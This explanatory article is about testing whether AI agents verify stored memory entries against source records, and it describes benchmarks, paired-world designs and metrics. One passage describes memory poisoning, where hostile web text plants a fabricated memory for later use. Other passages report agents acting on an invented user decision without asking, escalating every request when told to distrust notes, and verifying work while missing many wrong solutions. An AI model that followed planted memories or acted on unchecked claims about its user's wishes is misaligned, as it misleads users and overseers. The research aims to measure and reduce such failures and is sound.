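# Do AI agents check retrieved memory against source data?

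## Stored memory, source data and what counts as checking

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as opening files, querying databases or sending messages. Many agents now keep notes between sessions and later treat them as knowledge about the project. Some of these notes are false or out of date, which does little harm if the agent looks at the source data before it acts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test whether agents do this.

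Philip Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes an everyday case from his work running a team of software agents. He was watching one agent's reasoning on screen when he read a line to the effect that Phil had decided the job should go a certain way. He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which could not tell where the line came from. An earlier agent had written it into a shared set of documents that later agents read. The agent corrected the document and carried on. Ward reports that this has happened a few times. His account is one engineer's recollection, and he believes an earlier model invented the line but has not traced it. He caught it only because he happened to be watching, so nobody knows how many similar entries passed unnoticed.

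### How an agent comes to have a memory

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, the text the model reads before writing more. The agent in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has three tools: one lists the items in a request, one tests whether an item passes verification, and one publishes the item or holds it back. The software does not require the test before publishing, so the model decides whether to run it first.

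When a session ends, its prompt is lost. A *memory store* is whatever persists and can reach a model later. *Agent memory*, an undated overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), lists files, searchable document collections, extracted facts and graphs of relationships among the forms in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a folder of plain text files for each project. It loads the start of an index file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) into every conversation, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. These notes include decisions and deadlines that the model could not work out from the code.

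Here, a *memory entry* is one stored statement that an agent can retrieve in a later session. A *source record* is the original data or document that can confirm or refute it. For the sentence about Ward, the source record would be the conversation in which he made the decision, but there was no such conversation. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so the transcript that would refute a note may no longer exist.

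*Retrieval* is the step that puts entries back into a prompt. Some systems load the most recent entries. Others search for entries that resemble the question, but resemblance doesn't reliably show whether an entry is still true. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later stored another that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both statements match a question about his current team roughly equally well. Across the benchmark's real facts, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

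Most stores do not keep conversations word for word. In *consolidation*, a memory system rewrites conversations or records into short stored facts. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes how the memory library Mem0 does this. One model call extracts candidate facts from each pair of messages, and a second compares each candidate with similar stored facts and chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry. Entries are in the model's wording and can sound more certain than the original remark.

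A *provenance link* is a pointer from an entry to the source record behind it. GitHub (2026) gives an example in an engineering post about Copilot, its coding assistant. While reviewing a change, an agent notices that the same version number appears in three files. It stores the rule that the three must match, along with the file names and line numbers. A later agent can open those lines. Individual subscribers have had this kind of memory on by default since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

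The link from a memory entry to its source record is easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of its consolidation step rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance data outside the list. A link that survives may still go unused, or as Nakayashiki (2026) puts it in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, "provenance availability is not provenance use." Nakayashiki treats the link as a historical fact that the entry came from a particular record on a particular day, which remains true after a newer record has replaced the old one. The link is then still correct even though the entry is wrong, and an agent learns of the change only if it follows the link.

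### Ways an entry can be wrong

A *wrong entry* is a memory entry that is incorrect when the agent uses it. The evidence needed to expose it depends on why it is wrong.

Some entries are false from the start, as the one about Ward was. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 entries that two memory-writing pipelines had produced from collections of long conversations. They found no support for 17–21% of the entries, even after searching the earlier conversation beyond the passages each entry cited. Typically, the pipeline had added a relation between facts. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them, but a conversation may supply only the first two. Some unsupported entries may still be true (the user may really have moved for the job), so the share of false entries was probably lower. About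 60% of the entries that looked unsupported from their own citations had support elsewhere in the conversation, so an agent that follows an incomplete provenance link may reject a true entry.

A *stale entry* was true when written but no longer is. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, describes an agent that queries a database, gets a count of 343 linked accounts and saves the answer. Nine days after the date of the data the agent used, someone corrects an error in the database, but the saved answer later goes into a fraud report. The entry is stale if it is read as a statement about what the database contained, but if it is read as a statement about the accounts themselves, it was false from the start. Either way, rerunning the query would show that the saved count no longer matches the database. Entries can also go stale without anyone contradicting them. *STALE* (2026) is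 a benchmark for cases in which a later observation undermines an earlier memory but nothing explicitly links the two. For example, if a user mentions a broken leg, a saved note that they cycle to work is probably out of date, even if they never said they had stopped.

Attackers can also plant entries. AAIF's overview describes research on "sleeper memory poisoning", in which hostile text in a web page, document or code repository leads an assistant to save a fabricated memory. The memory goes unused until a later conversation brings it up, when the page is no longer in the prompt. Like an honest mistake, a planted entry is false from the start, but somebody worded it so that a model would accept it. Its provenance link may lead back to the attacker's page, which will match the entry, so checking it requires a source the attacker does not control.

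In the last kind, all the stored records are accurate. In a simulated history from Wang and colleagues, an agent verifies a software library and stores the fact that it passed. The library uses a model signed with a certain key. Many sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. The library would now fail verification, although the stored entry still correctly records the earlier pass. Because the user mentioned only the key, a search for news about the library would find nothing. To find the fault, the agent has to run the verification again or trace what the old result depended on.

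### What a check is, and what only resembles one

A *check* is an action that fetches evidence able to contradict a memory entry. The evidence must be new to the prompt and arrive before the agent relies on the entry.

Copilot's memory system includes a check in this sense. It instructs the agent to open the cited lines of code before applying an entry and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the entry. *PreAct* (2026) describes a similar check for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent saves a finished task as a small program and, when replaying it, compares each step with the live screen before acting. For Ward's agent, checking would have meant asking Ward.

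GitHub tested its design by seeding repositories with false memory entries that contradicted the code, and it reports that the agents caught and corrected them in every test case. Its post doesn't say how many cases there were. The result is encouraging, but the test covers an easy version of the problem, because the agents were explicitly told to verify entries and the false ones cited irrelevant or nonexistent places in the code. A false entry would be harder to spot if it cited a real passage that used to support it.

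Rereading a memory entry does not check it, because the agent gets back the same text, which cannot contradict the entry. The log will still show a file read that ran without error. Comparing the entry with a second note derived from the same conversation is hardly better. Liu and Zhao do not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims that come from the same history.

Asking the model whether it is confident is not a check either, because the answer comes from the same model reading the same prompt. Such self-reports carry some information, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, cite earlier findings that they run too high and are unreliable when a model is confidently wrong, which is when a check would be most useful. Their own system uses stated confidence as one of several inputs when it estimates the chance of error. Pressure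 from a user is not a check either, because it adds no evidence. In Zhang's example, the user asks "are you sure it isn't 100?", and the right response is to keep to 343.

Choosing between two statements already in the prompt is harder to distinguish from a check, because the agent does weigh evidence. If both of the cyclist's teams appear in the prompt and the model correctly picks the later one, it has resolved a conflict, but something else retrieved the evidence. Nakayashiki points out that benchmarks for stale memory generally work this way, with the invalidating evidence already in the prompt. A good score on such a benchmark shows that a model can use a correction it is given, but not that it would look for one. Testing that requires keeping the correction out of the prompt until the agent requests it.

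Earlier studies, now mainly of historical interest, tested how models responded when supplied text conflicted with what they had learned in training, and gave them no way to look further. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models of that time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, readily accepted a coherent passage contradicting their beliefs when it was the only evidence, but kept those beliefs when they also saw a supporting passage. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, found that six models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the supplied document in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases, and did so less often when the wrong answer was implausible.

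Automatic expiry doesn't compare a memory with its source, though it also gets mistaken for checking. Copilot's entries expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026), which limits how long an unrefreshed entry can mislead anyone. But a colleague can change the code the day after an agent writes an entry, and the outdated entry could then remain for weeks.

### When relying on memory is reasonable

Relying on a stored entry without checking it is often sensible, because an agent that checked everything would have little use for a memory. Wang and colleagues note that in many deployments memory saves the agent from repeating verification work, such as security scans, compliance reviews and laboratory tests, which are slow or cost money each time.

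The other study, on when a memory is safe enough to act on, shows that an agent cannot decide this from the entry alone. Wang and colleagues imagine a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted it since, and the system assigns it a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents there, confirming the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm first, and decline to send if it cannot. The address, its age and its source are the same in both cases, and only the consequences of an error differ. A check is also useful only if it could change what the agent does next, so there is no reason to ask if the agent would send the parcel whatever the answer.

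*Uncritical acceptance* means relying on a memory entry without checking it when a check was available and worth doing. If the transcript behind a note is gone and nobody is there to ask, an agent that relies on the note may be mistaken, but it has not accepted the note uncritically. The definition applies whether or not the entry is true. An agent that sends the valuable parcel to an unconfirmed address has accepted the entry uncritically even if the parcel arrives, so a count of bad outcomes would miss this case. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influences an action from what supports it. They write that a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing".

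Ward's agent met both conditions. Ward was at his desk, and asking him would have taken far less work than building the opposite of what he wanted. But he had designed the system so that agents would interrupt him only when it mattered, and an entry with his name on it looks like a decision he has already made.

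## Designing a test that mixes true and false memories

Ward found one false entry because he happened to be watching. Searching ordinary logs for more cases would not show how often agents accept false entries, because nobody knows which of the other entries are false. Researchers therefore build scenarios in which they decide which entries are true, and see whether the agent checks them against the source data.

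In an invented example, an on-call agent repairs an online shop's systems. It can read an incident log, in which earlier agents wrote notes about past failures, and it can query the system logs, which the machines write automatically. When the shop's main database fails, the agent can switch to the backup, which takes a minute, or repair the main database, which closes the shop for an hour. An entry in the incident log says, "The backup stopped copying orders on 3 March. Do not switch to it." If the entry is true, switching loses every order since 3 March. If it is false, because an earlier agent mistook a short delay for a breakdown, trusting it closes the shop for an hour unnecessarily. The agent could check the entry with one query to the backup's copying log. The test consists of 40 outages, and in each one the right choice depends on whether an entry of this kind is true. Twenty of the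 entries are true and 20 are false.

### Building a scenario

The experimenter should settle the facts before any text is written. In many memory benchmarks, a model writes a long conversation first, and somebody then extracts questions and answers from it. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit of LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of this kind, that found 99 of its 1,540 answers wrong enough to corrupt the score. Spencer's program starts with a timeline of facts about a fictional person, with start and end dates for each. A language model then writes chats and emails containing those facts, and a further step confirms that each fact appears in the text. Stale entries are easy to score because the timeline shows when each fact stops being true. In the on-call test, the experimenter would decide whether the backup is complete, generate the system logs to match, and only then write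 the incident entry.

A model that writes the text may also add unrequested details, which a search for missing facts will not find. Spencer therefore gave another model the entire text and asked it to answer every question. It answered 215 of 220 correctly, and this audit exposed one case where the writing model had made something up. In all five failures, the only evidence for the fact was an email from somebody else, and the model declined to state the claim as fact. For the on-call test, the equivalent is to give a model the entry and the right system log and ask which repair to choose. If it often chooses wrong, the scenario may be unclear, and a wrong repair in the real test would be weak evidence that the agent failed to check.

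Either the experimenter or an agent can write the entries. Nakayashiki wrote his from templates, varying the wording but keeping the numbers and the order of clauses constant. In their study of when a memory is safe to act on, Wang and colleagues had an agent work through an earlier session and store only what it had seen through a tool or heard from the user. Entries made this way are true when written and sound like an agent's notes, but the experimenter has less control over them.

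The source record must be available through the agent's tools but absent from its prompt. Nakayashiki made the search as easy as he could. A single request naming an entry returns the original record and any newer record that has replaced it, so an agent can miss the correction only by not making the request. In a real system, an agent might also search in the wrong place. Nakayashiki's design separates these two failures, but it makes checking easier than it often is.

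The right decision also has to depend on the entry. If the main database were beyond repair, the agent would have to switch to the backup whatever the entry contained. Wang and colleagues test for this dependence by freezing the action an agent proposes, reversing the facts behind it one at a time, and running the action again to see whether the outcome changes. If no single reversal changes it, they reverse facts in pairs. For the on-call test, it is enough to confirm that changing the backup's state changes which repair is right.

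The software records each call with its arguments, its result and its place in the sequence, along with the repair the agent chose. A program can score a choice between two repairs, but free-text answers usually need a model as judge, and judges can disagree. When Spencer had a second model re-judge 8,985 answers, the two models agreed on 87.9%, and nearly all the disagreements were over answers that only the first had accepted.

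### Why the store needs both kinds of entry

If all 40 entries were false, an agent that always did the opposite of what the incident log advised would make 40 correct repairs without opening a system log. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) describes a similar problem. Its agents decided whether to grant a user access based on a stored note about her clearance. When the note was false, an instruction not to trust it, and to escalate any decision that depended on it, eliminated wrongful grants on all five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4o-mini. But when the note was correct, all five models escalated every request. A test with only false notes would not have shown that the instruction stopped the agents from deciding at all.

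A store with few false entries has the opposite fault. If 5% are wrong, an agent that accepts every entry is right 95% of the time. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary agents, assuming each must choose between two repairs, exactly one of which is right.

| Agent's behaviour | 5% of entries wrong | 50% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every entry | 95% right | 50% right | 0% right |
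| Rejects every entry | 5% right | 50% right | 100% right |
| Checks every entry but misreads one log in ten | 90% right | 90% right | 90% right |

If few memory entries in the test are wrong, an agent that never checks them scores higher than one that always does. Overall accuracy is (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *b*, where *w* is the share of entries that are wrong, *a* is the agent's accuracy on true entries and *b* is its accuracy on wrong ones. If half the entries are wrong, neither agent has an advantage. It is still better to report *a* and *b* separately, because readers can then calculate overall accuracy using the value of *w* for their own memory store.

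If an agent discovers that half its notes are false, it has good reason to check all of them, and its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it treats a store with few errors. In the on-call test, each outage therefore begins in a fresh session, the agent isn't told how earlier outages turned out, and the prompt doesn't mention the proportion of false entries.

Real agents can often decline to act, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can score well by refusing every action, since it then causes no harm and uses no resources on checking. They therefore report coverage, the share of cases in which the agent eventually acts, next to every safety figure. They also run two simple agents for comparison, one that always proceeds without checking and one that makes every useful check its resources allow. A score is easier to interpret alongside these agents' results on the same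 cases.

### Paired worlds

Even in equal numbers, the true and false entries could differ in subject. If most of the false ones concerned databases and most of the true ones networks, an agent that generally distrusted database notes would seem to tell true entries from false ones. *Paired worlds* remove this problem. The experimenter runs each scenario in two versions with identical memory text, and the entry is true in one and false in the other. The 40 outages are 20 scenarios, each run twice. In both versions of the database failure, the agent gets the same alert, note about 3 March and tools, but the copying log shows a breakdown in one version and uninterrupted copying in the other.

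Until it queries that log, the agent cannot know which version it is in. Wang and colleagues conclude that any agent must behave the same way in both up to its first check, apart from chance. We should therefore not expect more checking when the entry is false. If the checking rates differ by more than chance, the prompt contains a clue to which version the agent is in. Nakayashiki tested his own set-up this way. The first prompts in his two versions were byte-for-byte identical, and the choice of what to check differed between conditions by at most 4.2 percentage points, which is within chance.

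Pairs also allow stricter scoring, in which an agent gets credit only if it is right in both versions. An agent that always switches to the backup would be right in 20 of the 40 outages but would get credit for none of the 20 pairs. An agent that chose by coin toss would get credit for about five.

*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark of 64 types of scientific decision. In one type, two laboratory notebooks report the same result, p = 0.03. One researcher fixed the outcome and stopping rule in advance, while the other looked at twenty outcomes and stopped when one crossed the threshold. Only the first result can confirm a hypothesis. The benchmark changes one decisive value between two versions of a case and scores whether the model's answers change, or stay the same, as they should. With the relevant relations spelled out in the prompt, Mistral-7B made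 69% of single decisions correctly, but its two answers changed or stayed the same as they should in only 56% of pairs. Phi-3.5-mini scored 61% and 44%, and Qwen3-14B scored 99% or more on both. These are small models, and the experiment did not test whether they check memory against source data, because the decisive value was already in their prompts. But it shows that a model can do passably on single cases largely through a fixed preference for one answer.

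Some of Pan and Chen's pairs call for the same answer in both versions. An on-call test could likewise include a version in which the copying log differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as the machine's name. An agent that changed its repair because of that detail would be reacting to differences whether or not they were relevant.

### Controls

The version with a true entry is already a control, because it shows what happens when a check confirms the entry. Nakayashiki found that showing agents a record that agreed with the entry hardly changed their decisions. So when a conflicting record does change them, the cause is probably its content rather than the presence of another document.

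Removing the entry shows whether the agent was using it. If the on-call agent repairs the main database even when the incident log is empty, its correct choice in the true version did not depend on the note. An agent can also do better with an empty memory than with a bad one. *When Memory Lies* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, navigated a simulated space containing deadly holes. Relying on an out-of-date map in memory, it reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it reached its goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Comparing only two memory systems would not show whether both are worse than no memory.

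Even without memory, an agent does not behave the same way every time. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran tasks that an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved in at least two of three attempts. The agent had no memory in either the original attempts or the reruns, and it failed 9.7% of the reruns. Failures that appear after adding a memory should be compared with this rate. The researchers separately analyzed 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks the same agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A judge model traced 52% to a stored lesson that the agent had followed, and only 20% to a lesson that was itself wrong. Because an agent with a memory can fail for other reasons, the on-call test should run each version several times, with and without the entry.

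A third control makes the source record unreachable, for example by taking down the copying log in the on-call test. This shows whether the agent says it is unsure, hands the problem to a person or carries on as before. It also helps explain refusals. Kwon gave three of his models a reliable staff directory to compare with the stored note, while keeping an instruction to distrust the note, and they decided every case correctly. The earlier refusals came from having no second source. A test without one could not have shown whether an agent was avoiding decisions or had no means of making them.

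In the last control, the check succeeds but returns an unrelated record, such as the copying log of a different shop's backup. The agent should notice and query again. If it changes its repair anyway, the act of checking has influenced it more than anything it read. Nakayashiki used a random record from elsewhere in the archive. In his first version, the random record sometimes replaced the one the agent had asked for, a flaw he corrected in a later experiment.

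Pan and Chen apply the same idea to damaged evidence. They remove a piece of information that the decision needs, then either restore it or make an edit of the same size somewhere irrelevant. Restoring the information improved decisions more than the irrelevant edit did, by 27 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, 33 for Gemma-3-12B and 15 for Mistral-7B. Phi-3.5-mini did no better with the information restored than with the irrelevant edit, so it was not using the restored information.

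### Making an entry wrong

The most direct method is to edit the entry. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, did this to test a filter that decides which statements an agent may save. The filter asks a language model several times how well the source text supports a statement, and admits the statement if the average score is high enough. Their artificial benchmark, MemContam, has 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. A model produced the false ones by changing a number, adding a negation, swapping a name, or appending a clause that contradicts the rest. They built two more benchmarks from existing collections of long conversations, making each false statement by changing exactly one detail. For example, they changed "Sweden" to "Germany" in "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago." In each of the three benchmarks, half of the statements are false, so a filter that admits everything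 produces a store that is 50% false.

Using Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, the filter reduced the false share to 1.2% on MemContam, but only to 34.1% and 36.7% on the two sets of conversations. The filter made different errors on those two sets. The percentages imply that it accepted about 15 of 50 false statements and rejected 21 of 50 true ones on the first set, while on the second it accepted about 22 of 41 false statements and kept nearly all the true ones. Zhang and Li treat the MemContam result as an upper bound, partly because the model that judged the statements belonged to the same family as the one that wrote them. The appended clause also makes the task easier. For example, a note that the backup stopped copying on 3 March "although copying continued without interruption" contradicts itself, so a model can reject it without checking a log.

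Because the software supplies the supporting text, these benchmarks do not test whether an agent would look for it. Anyone reusing the method could also miss a filter's effect on the agent's final answers. On the two conversational benchmarks, Zhang and Li put the true version of every test fact into memory beforehand. The quality of the final answers then barely depended on what the filter did, because a false entry does less damage when the correct one is also in memory.

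Editing the entry also gives the true and false versions different text, which rules out paired worlds. The alternative is to leave the entry alone and change what it describes. Nakayashiki does this by *supersession*, in which a later record replaces the one the entry came from. In his main scenario, an agent's memory repeats a report from day 31 that a discount drove customers away and should not be used again. In one world the report still stands. In the other, a new report on day 68 withdraws the finding, but nobody updates the memory. The agent chooses what to check on day 76 and makes its decision on day 79. The old report still agrees with the memory, so an agent that found only that report would have no reason to doubt the memory.

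Wang and colleagues change facts without adding a document that records the change. Their agent works on a simulated phone and stores facts about contacts and settings. The software then takes a snapshot and alters the phone's state without showing the agent. A stored telephone number may no longer be right, for example, and the agent can discover this only by looking it up again. Because the simulation replays exactly from the snapshot, different agents can face the same change. The test has ten variants, which include most of the controls above. In some, nothing changes or only an irrelevant fact does. In others, one or two important facts change, the source is unavailable, or a check sometimes gives the wrong answer. In further variants, two sources disagree, the agent can choose between an unreliable check that uses few resources and a reliable one that uses more, or an entry has a misleading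 label for how far to trust it.

The change can also appear in the agent's prompt. *MemHarness* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite the description of a simulated household, altering a single fact so that a stored memory no longer applies. This keeps the memory text constant, but an agent can pass by reading the prompt carefully, without making a call.

These errors are all deliberate, whereas those in Lee and colleagues' test arise on their own. A model is given records of an agent's past attempts, labelled only by whether each succeeded, and writes lessons for later attempts. It sometimes misidentifies why an attempt succeeded or failed. According to one lesson, a task involving a lamp was finished once an object stood beside the lit lamp, although the attempt it came from showed otherwise. Such errors are probably more like those in real memory stores than a swapped name is. But someone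 has to work out afterwards which lessons are wrong, and there is no matching case in which the same lesson is right. Hidden changes and supersession are therefore better methods for measuring whether agents check their memories. The on-call test follows them by keeping the incident entry fixed and changing the system logs.

### What can still go wrong

A model may be able to identify the false entries without checking the logs. Apart from clumsy wording, the most common reason is that the entries contradict facts it learned in training. *CMI-Mem* (2026) discusses a benchmark that plants facts contradicting real-world knowledge and marks an answer correct if it repeats the planted fact. A model may detect the conflict and give the real-world answer, so the score partly reflects what it learned in training. Fictional names and events prevent this. To check for clues, researchers can show a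 model the entries without any logs and ask which are false. If it does better than chance, the entries contain a clue. Paired worlds rule out this kind of clue within each pair because both versions share the same text, although an implausible note could still prompt more checking than usual in both.

The experimenter also writes the scenario, and may write it badly. In one of Nakayashiki's scenarios, a company had to decide whether to change suppliers. According to the text, the contract would expire in three days, but a source record gave six weeks for bringing in the new supplier. Of the 20 agents that saw the up-to-date record and still didn't switch, 17 mentioned the deadline. After he corrected that one sentence and ran the test again, decisions in line with the current record rose from 130 to 146 out of 150. The agents in the first run had read the evidence and found a sensible reason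 not to switch, but the scoring counted them as failures. Kwon notes that granting access on the basis of a stored clearance is wrong in his own scenarios because he defined it so, and that some organisations might allow it.

Invented material is also tidier than real material. Spencer says this of his fictional users, and the same is true of an incident log with one relevant note per outage. A real log might have several notes that partly disagree, some about the wrong machine.

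How often real memory entries are wrong is unknown, and the available figures measure different things. Liu and Zhao's audit counted unsupported entries, not false ones. In Spencer's tests, the better of two methods for writing memories lost or distorted about 15% of the facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of two personal agents after a replay of past conversations. Of the stored proposals that a user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared in memory as confirmed. One of the agents, Hermes, kept an outdated value after a revision in 27–47% of cases. The experimenters chose both situations because errors were likely, so these high figures do not show how many entries in an ordinary store are wrong.

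A test with 20 true and 20 false entries shows how an agent behaves when it retrieves a false entry, but not how often it will retrieve one. An agent that accepts 60% of false entries will be misled by about 6 of every 1,000 entries it uses if 1% of them are false, and by about 120 if 20% are.

A model might also recognise that it is in a test and take more care than usual. Using paired worlds doesn't correct for this, because the extra care would raise the checking rate in both versions. One precaution is to mix the test cases into a larger amount of routine work. Spencer plants false claims in otherwise ordinary email, and only 14 of the 275 questions in his main set concern them. Similarly, the on-call agent could handle many outages that don't involve memory. If it checks less often when the test cases are rare, the original result probably overstated how often it normally checks.

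The last risk is that researchers may change their rules after seeing the results, for example by counting a borderline query as a check or dropping a scenario that didn't work. Nakayashiki guarded against this by fixing and timestamping his plans before each run, but for the first three runs he put the plan in a public registry only afterwards. He deposited the later plans before the first model call that counted, which is stronger evidence, though he thought of those experiments after seeing the earlier results. Spencer admits to a similar problem, since he designed his best memory system after watching a previous version fail on the same questions. The six users in his longer test came after the design was fixed, and he gives that result more weight. For the on-call test, the plan should state before the first outage which log queries count as a check for each entry, which repair is right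 in each version, and how to treat a run that crashes.

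## Measuring whether an agent checked

An agent *accepts* an incident entry if it chooses the repair that the entry favours, and *rejects* the entry if it chooses the other repair. The table gives invented results for an agent that has worked through all 40 outages of the on-call test.

| | 20 false entries | 20 true entries |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 12 | 10 |
| Accepted | 9 | 18 |
| Rejected | 11 | 2 |

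The agent chose the right repair in 29 outages (72.5%) by rejecting 11 false entries and accepting 18 true ones. This score does not measure how often it looked at the copying log or whether looking helped.

### Counting checks

The *checking rate* is the number of episodes in which the agent checked the entry its decision depended on, divided by the number in which it could have checked it. Here it is 22 ÷ 40, or 55%. The agent checked two more false entries than true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

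The checking rate does not show whether the agent interpreted the logs correctly. The agent accepted 9 false entries but left only 8 false entries unchecked, so it accepted at least one after opening the log that refuted it. If it accepted every unchecked entry, there was exactly one such case, and it accepted 18 entries without checking, 10 of which were true. But it may instead have rejected two of the unchecked false entries and accepted three others after misreading their logs. More checking would not prevent misreading, so researchers should publish the count for each combination of checking and accepting.

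*Checks per entry* is the number of checks divided by the number of entries the agent retrieved. If the on-call agent queried the right log twice in each of the 22 outages, the figure is 44 ÷ 40, or 1.1, even though it never checked 18 of the entries. In Nakayashiki's main experiments, agents had six entries and could check two. They always used both checks, so the figure was one third whichever entries they picked.

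A raw count of tool calls is even less informative, because many calls produce no evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 96 runs by web-browsing agents using o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. The agents averaged 12.3 steps per task, of which only 3.1 produced evidence a person could use to verify the answer.

### Reaching the right record in time

An agent may try to check and fail. Suppose the on-call agent queried a copying log in 29 outages. In three of them it opened the log of another shop's backup, and in four it opened the right log only after ordering the repair, which leaves the 22 outages that count as checks. The agent reached the right record in 26 of 29 attempts (90%), and 22 of those 26 were in time (85%). Reporting the two percentages separately shows whether the agent fails by opening the wrong record or by opening the right one too late, though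 neither measures whether it understood the record.

An agent can search almost every time and still miss much of the evidence it needs. In *Recall or Recheck?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 513 tasks on simulated phones. The agent's memory stops at an earlier date while the phone's contents continue to change, so some tasks need old records from memory, some need current data from the phone, and some need both. On tasks that needed old records, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.7-Flash searched both memory and the phone 98–99% of the time. But even with the best memory systems, agents recovered only about half of the old records they needed. When the researchers put the necessary records directly into the prompt, Qwen3.8-Max's success rate across all tasks rose from 56.3% to 79.3%. The missing records were in memory rather than in the source data, but in either case a high search rate doesn't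 show that the agent found what it needed.

To judge whether a check came in time, the experimenter has to define when the decision happens. Nakayashiki's agents choose their checks before a separate decision step, so no check can come too late. But they name a provisional action when they choose their checks, so they may already have a plan when the records arrive.

An agent that works freely has no such boundary. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. The study used language models to find the earliest point when each agent had a complete solution, and counted only the verification that came after it. The agents verified their work in 99.5% of runs but detected only 61.4% of the incorrect solutions. Checking after drafting a solution is reasonable when the agent can still revise it. But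 the on-call agent cannot undo a switch to an incomplete backup, so its test should treat the repair command as the decision and ignore any query that follows it.

### When checks are limited

If an agent has a *checking budget*, a limit on the number of checks it may make, a low checking rate may just reflect the limit. The *selection ratio* accounts for this by dividing the share of episodes in which the agent checked the critical entry by the share expected if it spread its checks evenly. With *k* checks for *n* entries, the expected share is *k*/*n*. Nakayashiki measured the ratio for six Claude and GPT-5.6 models, giving each six entries and between one and four checks.

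| Checks allowed | Expected share | Observed share | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 41.7% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 66.7% | 88.7% | 1.33 |

A ratio below 1 means the agents checked the critical entry less often than random choice would have. The ratio was below 1 with one or two checks and above 1 with four.

The ratio cannot exceed *n*/*k*, which is 6 for one check and 1.5 for four. The value of 1.33 is therefore close to its maximum, and at six checks the ratio would be 1 however the agents behaved. For this reason, the observed share should always appear next to the ratio. An agent that picks entries at random will score 1, and one that recognises the critical entry should score much higher.

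### Adoption and override

Some measures are based on the agent's conclusion. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put false content in the results that tools gave to agents, then looked for it in the final answers. Their *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the false content appears in the answer, out of all cases in which a tool showed it to the agent. If choosing the repair that a false entry favours counts as adopting it, the on-call agent's adoption rate is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. Because the rate leaves out cases in which the agent never saw the false content, an agent whose memory rarely retrieves false entries could have a high adoption rate and still make few mistakes.

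An agent may adopt a false statement because it doesn't know the correct answer. The *override rate* is therefore the adoption rate on only the items that the model answers correctly without the tool, which Yang and colleagues define as at least two correct answers in three attempts. On web searches, adoption averaged 68% across 14 models and override 56%, so the models often adopted false statements even on questions they could answer unaided. The override rate excludes questions a model cannot answer alone, where it most needs outside information. It also covers different questions for each model, so the rates are not strictly comparable between models.

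The override rate needs adapting for invented facts, because no model can know from training whether an imaginary shop's backup is complete. A model that guessed between the two repairs would still have a 50% chance of being right in at least two of three attempts. For the on-call test, "unaided" should mean that the agent has the system logs but not the incident entry. The override rate then measures how often a false entry misleads an agent that can solve the outage from the logs.

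### Combining true and false entries

None of these rates measures how an agent treats true entries. A more suspicious agent might accept only 2 of the 20 false entries, lowering the adoption rate from 45% to 10%. It looks much safer, but if it also accepts only 11 of the 20 true entries, it makes 29 correct repairs, the same number as the first agent. The first agent is more likely to close the shop for an hour unnecessarily, while the suspicious agent is more likely to switch to an incomplete backup and lose orders. Reporting both how often an agent accepts false entries and how often it rejects true ones makes this difference visible.

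*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests whether models call tools at the right times. Two small, older models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that needed a call and cases that did not). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many that did not need it.

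Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one response. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each entry gives the agent some amount of evidence that the entry is true, and that the agent accepts the entry if this evidence exceeds a threshold. True entries give more evidence on average. The *sensitivity index*, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for true and false entries, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

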